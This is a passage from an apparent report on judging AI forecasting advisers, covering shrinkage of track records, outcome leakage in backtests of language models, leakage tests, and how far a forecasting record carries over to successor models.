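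Shrinkage adds no evidence, and it needs a value for *t*, which must be estimated from other advisers. If many advisers have records worth 100 questions each and their observed leads have a standard deviation of 0.014, noise accounts for 0.0001 of the 0.0002 variance, so *t* is about 0.01. But a single year of fast progress pushes the scores of bulls and bears far apart and would make *t* look much too large, so the estimate should come from several years or from questions on many subjects. Shrinkage may also undervalue an exceptional adviser, whose short record looks the same as a lucky one.

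### Testing AI advisers on past questions

Developers can ask a language model forecasting questions from a past year, such as 2023, and score the answers immediately because the outcomes are known. These backtests could in principle cover several years of fast and slow AI progress, but the results may be misleading if the model's training data included the outcomes.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways answers can leak. The choice of questions can reveal them. One set contained only questions that had resolved by January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. A "no" could not have been known until 2036, so the answer had to be yes. At least 3.8% of that set had resolved early in this way. Search engines can also leak later information. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December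 2018 still gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became famous only later. Developers' stated training cutoff dates are also unreliable because they can leave out later stages of training.

Even slight knowledge of the outcomes from training data can improve a model's score more than a real advantage in forecasting skill. If memory moves a forecast halfway towards the outcome, the error halves, so the squared error falls by 75%. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, gave two copies of a language model the same extra training, except that one copy's documents stated how certain forecasting questions had turned out. One such document per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 16 per question improved it by about 0.04.

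Questions about AI progress are especially prone to leakage, because knowing how the common driver turned out helps a forecaster on all of them. In the model of fast and slow years, a forecaster who knows only that the year was fast can say 70% instead of 50% on every question and gain 0.04 on each. The training data of a language model trained in 2026 includes the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, even if it doesn't include the benchmark score in the question.

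Leaks also distort comparisons between models. In Douven's test of 15 models, the average forecast of the small local models had a Brier score 35.8% worse than that of the large commercial models. On the 94 questions that resolved after every model's cutoff, the gap was 8.9%, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.53. With so few questions, chance probably caused some of the changes in rank.

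The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions resolved before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this check can't isolate leakage, because a model can also do better on some dates for legitimate reasons, such as knowing more about the months near its cutoff. They took questions that had all resolved after the cutoffs of five leading models and split them into earlier and later halves. Four of the models did significantly better on the earlier half, which an auditor would have read as leakage.

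They propose two better comparisons. One tests for a sudden drop in accuracy at the cutoff, since legitimate knowledge should decline gradually. The other measures how accuracy changes over the same dates for a second model that can't have seen the answers. They combined the two by comparing GPT-5.5's answers to old questions with forecasts that earlier GPT-5 models had made before the outcomes were known. GPT-5.5's advantage fell by 0.078 at its cutoff in December 2025. The true leak per question may be smaller, because the drop in the experiment with two copies was about double the actual inflation. They found no significant leak in several other models, but those tests could reliably detect only leaks of about 0.05 or more, which is five times an edge of 0.01.

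*HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) prevents leaks through search by giving models a frozen archive of Reddit posts, restricted to those written before a chosen date. It scores each forecast against the outcome and compares it with the market price from the same date. All nine models tested were older than the questions. Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight models, with the largest improvement from 0.234 to 0.179. The 216 questions may somewhat overstate the archive's benefit, because an automated filter kept those with strong evidence and judged the evidence partly by whether it supported the actual outcome.

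Paleka and colleagues recommend several separate test periods with different starting dates, so that one lucky bet on a common driver can't decide the results in all of them. This is nearly impossible to do cleanly for a current model, because it may have seen the answer to any question that resolved before its training cutoff. For GPT-5.5, that leaves less than a year of usable questions, or about one test period. Older models have longer usable periods, but the foundation wouldn't use them as advisers. Researchers can train new models on text from before a given date, but Zhang and Stadie note that a model with a cutoff early enough for every question is too outdated to stand in for the current one. Backtests are therefore useful for comparing prompts and search methods, but they are much weaker evidence that an AI adviser can judge the pace of AI.

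### After a new model arrives

An AI adviser's record belongs to a particular model, and developers often replace models within a year, whereas a human adviser can build up a record over decades. Even with a perfectly balanced set of 100 questions a year, it would take more than five years to show an edge of 0.01.

The successor is usually more capable, but it may not keep the earlier model's forecasting advantage. Merrill and colleagues found that larger versions of Llama 3.1, and versions with more training after the first stage, gave worse numeric forecasts of growth trends that later broke. Claude Opus 4.6 was also probably worse than Opus 4.1 on the Polymarket questions that Li and colleagues used. A new version may forecast better on average but worse on the questions that matter to the foundation.

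Records from earlier versions of a model still provide some evidence about later ones. Suppose the true edges of successive versions have a correlation of 0.7, which is a guess. With the same *t* and *s* as before, a record worth 100 independent questions for the old model gives the foundation as much evidence about its successor as 32 questions answered by the successor itself. For the version after that, the equivalent is 14 questions. Even an endless record for the old model would be worth only about 96 questions for the next one. The record is more useful for later versions if much of the skill lies in parts that stay the same, such as the search system or the way an adviser combines several forecasts.

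The old model's archived forecasts also provide a clean baseline, since nobody knew the outcomes when it made them. Asking the new model the same questions would be unfair because it may have learned the outcomes in training, as GPT-5.5's drop at its cutoff suggests. The foundation could keep using the old model, but its knowledge would become outdated. It could also run both versions for a season on the same open questions. If their forecasts typically differ by 5 percentage points, it would need about 620 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 0.005, and the developer may well have released another version before those questions resolve.
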